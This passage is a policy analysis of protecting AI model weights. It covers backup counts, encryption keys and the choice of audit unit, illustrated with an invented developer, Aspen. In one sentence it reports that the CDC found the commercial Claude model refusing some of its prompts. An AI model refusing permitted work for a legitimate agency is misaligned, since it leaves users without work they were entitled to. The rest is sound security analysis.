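The second copy cuts the chance of total loss by 4.75 percentage points, while the third cuts it by only about 0.24 points. Each adds roughly 2 points to the chance of theft. A developer that keeps copies only for recovery should stop at two or three and spend its money on protecting them.

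The copies are less independent than the table assumes. The strikes on the UAE took out two data centres on the same day, so two copies in neighbouring buildings may be little better than one. One stolen administrator password may also open every copy. In that case, a fourth or fifth copy adds less danger than the table suggests, and protecting the password matters more than reducing the number of copies.

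Encryption lets a developer keep a backup of its model weights in a distant vault at little risk, because a thief who takes the copy without the key cannot use it. The developer must then protect the key as carefully as the weights and keep a spare key somewhere else, since the backup is worthless if the only key is lost in a fire at the main site.

Copies that serve customers are harder to protect because the chips normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Keeping the decrypted weights inside the accelerator's protected memory would help, but current products don't meet the strictest draft standard for doing so. A developer that serves a model from 20 data centres has a good commercial reason for all 20 copies, but it should count them as 20 places to defend, even if its recovery plan lists them as backups.

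### Choosing the unit of audit

An auditor can start from a site, a company, a model, or the people and organisations that hold access and keys. The table shows how much each starting point would have helped with the losses of 2026 and with a theft of weights.

| Unit of audit | Gulf strikes | Pentagon designation | June export order | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Good on buildings, power and distance between backups | No help | No help | Covers only theft from that site |
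| Company | Covers recovery plans, but may miss customers without backups | Covers the contract dispute, but may miss customers without a substitute | Could test whether it can cut off some users and keep others | Covers its own copies, but may miss its partners' |
| Model | Good if the record includes every place it runs | Good if the record includes who relies on it | Good, since the order named two models | Good if the record includes every copy |
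| Holders of access and keys | Little help | Little help | Could show which foreign staff would lose access | Best, because it follows the ways to reach the weights |

Site audits are cheap to organise, and governments have decades of experience with them. They suit chip factories, where the building, the machines and the skills are in one place. They suit AI developers less well, mainly because auditors can infer little about other sites from a clean result at one. Suppose Aspen, an invented developer, runs one model at 12 sites, some its own and the others owned by three cloud providers. An auditor could visit all 12 without learning that a contractor in a thirteenth building can log in to all of them.

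Auditing Aspen as a company would cover hiring, contracts and the powers of senior managers, and would reveal the contractor if Aspen hired him. But the auditor might have no right to examine the three cloud providers, and Aspen itself may not know what happens on their systems. In a real case, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov on partners' platforms. The auditor would also need a security clearance to examine classified copies.

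Size is a problem for company audits too. An audit of all of Google would cover an advertising business, phones and a video site as well as the model weights. Limiting the audit to the relevant part of the company solves this, as long as it still covers shared services such as the login system.

An audit that starts from a model examines what customers depend on. The record must name the exact version and its settings. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards differ from those of Claude Gov, so an auditor who had tested only Claude Gov would have missed the problem. The weakness of auditing by model is that models change every few months and a fault in a data centre's power supply affects all the models there, so auditors could examine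 the same fault many times under different names.

Auditing those with access means listing everyone who can read or alter the weights, release an update or switch the model off, then checking how well each person or organisation is protected. In Aspen's case that might mean auditing four organisations instead of 12 sites. This is the most direct way to look for theft and tampering. The appeals court relied on the point that Anthropic could in theory send out altered updates, and this kind of audit would have addressed it by establishing who could do so and who would have to approve them.

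Checking who has access to a model does little to protect it from earthquakes or drones. A list of authorised users also omits anyone who gets in through an unknown flaw, so auditors would have to test for that separately. The list itself is extremely sensitive because it would show a spy which people are most worth bribing. If a model's weights are open, there is no point in checking who can read them, but it is still useful to check who can publish a new version under the developer's name.

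For developers, it seems best to start with the model and use the other units where they fit. The record for each important model would show where it runs, who holds access and keys, which customers rely on it and what they would use instead. It should also show which government could order the model withdrawn, which few security audits cover. The auditor would then examine those with access for theft and tampering, and visit the sites whose loss the remaining capacity could not make up for.

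This would be expensive for a small developer, but not every model needs it. A developer with ten old models that nobody uses could delete their weights at no cost, leaving fewer models to steal.
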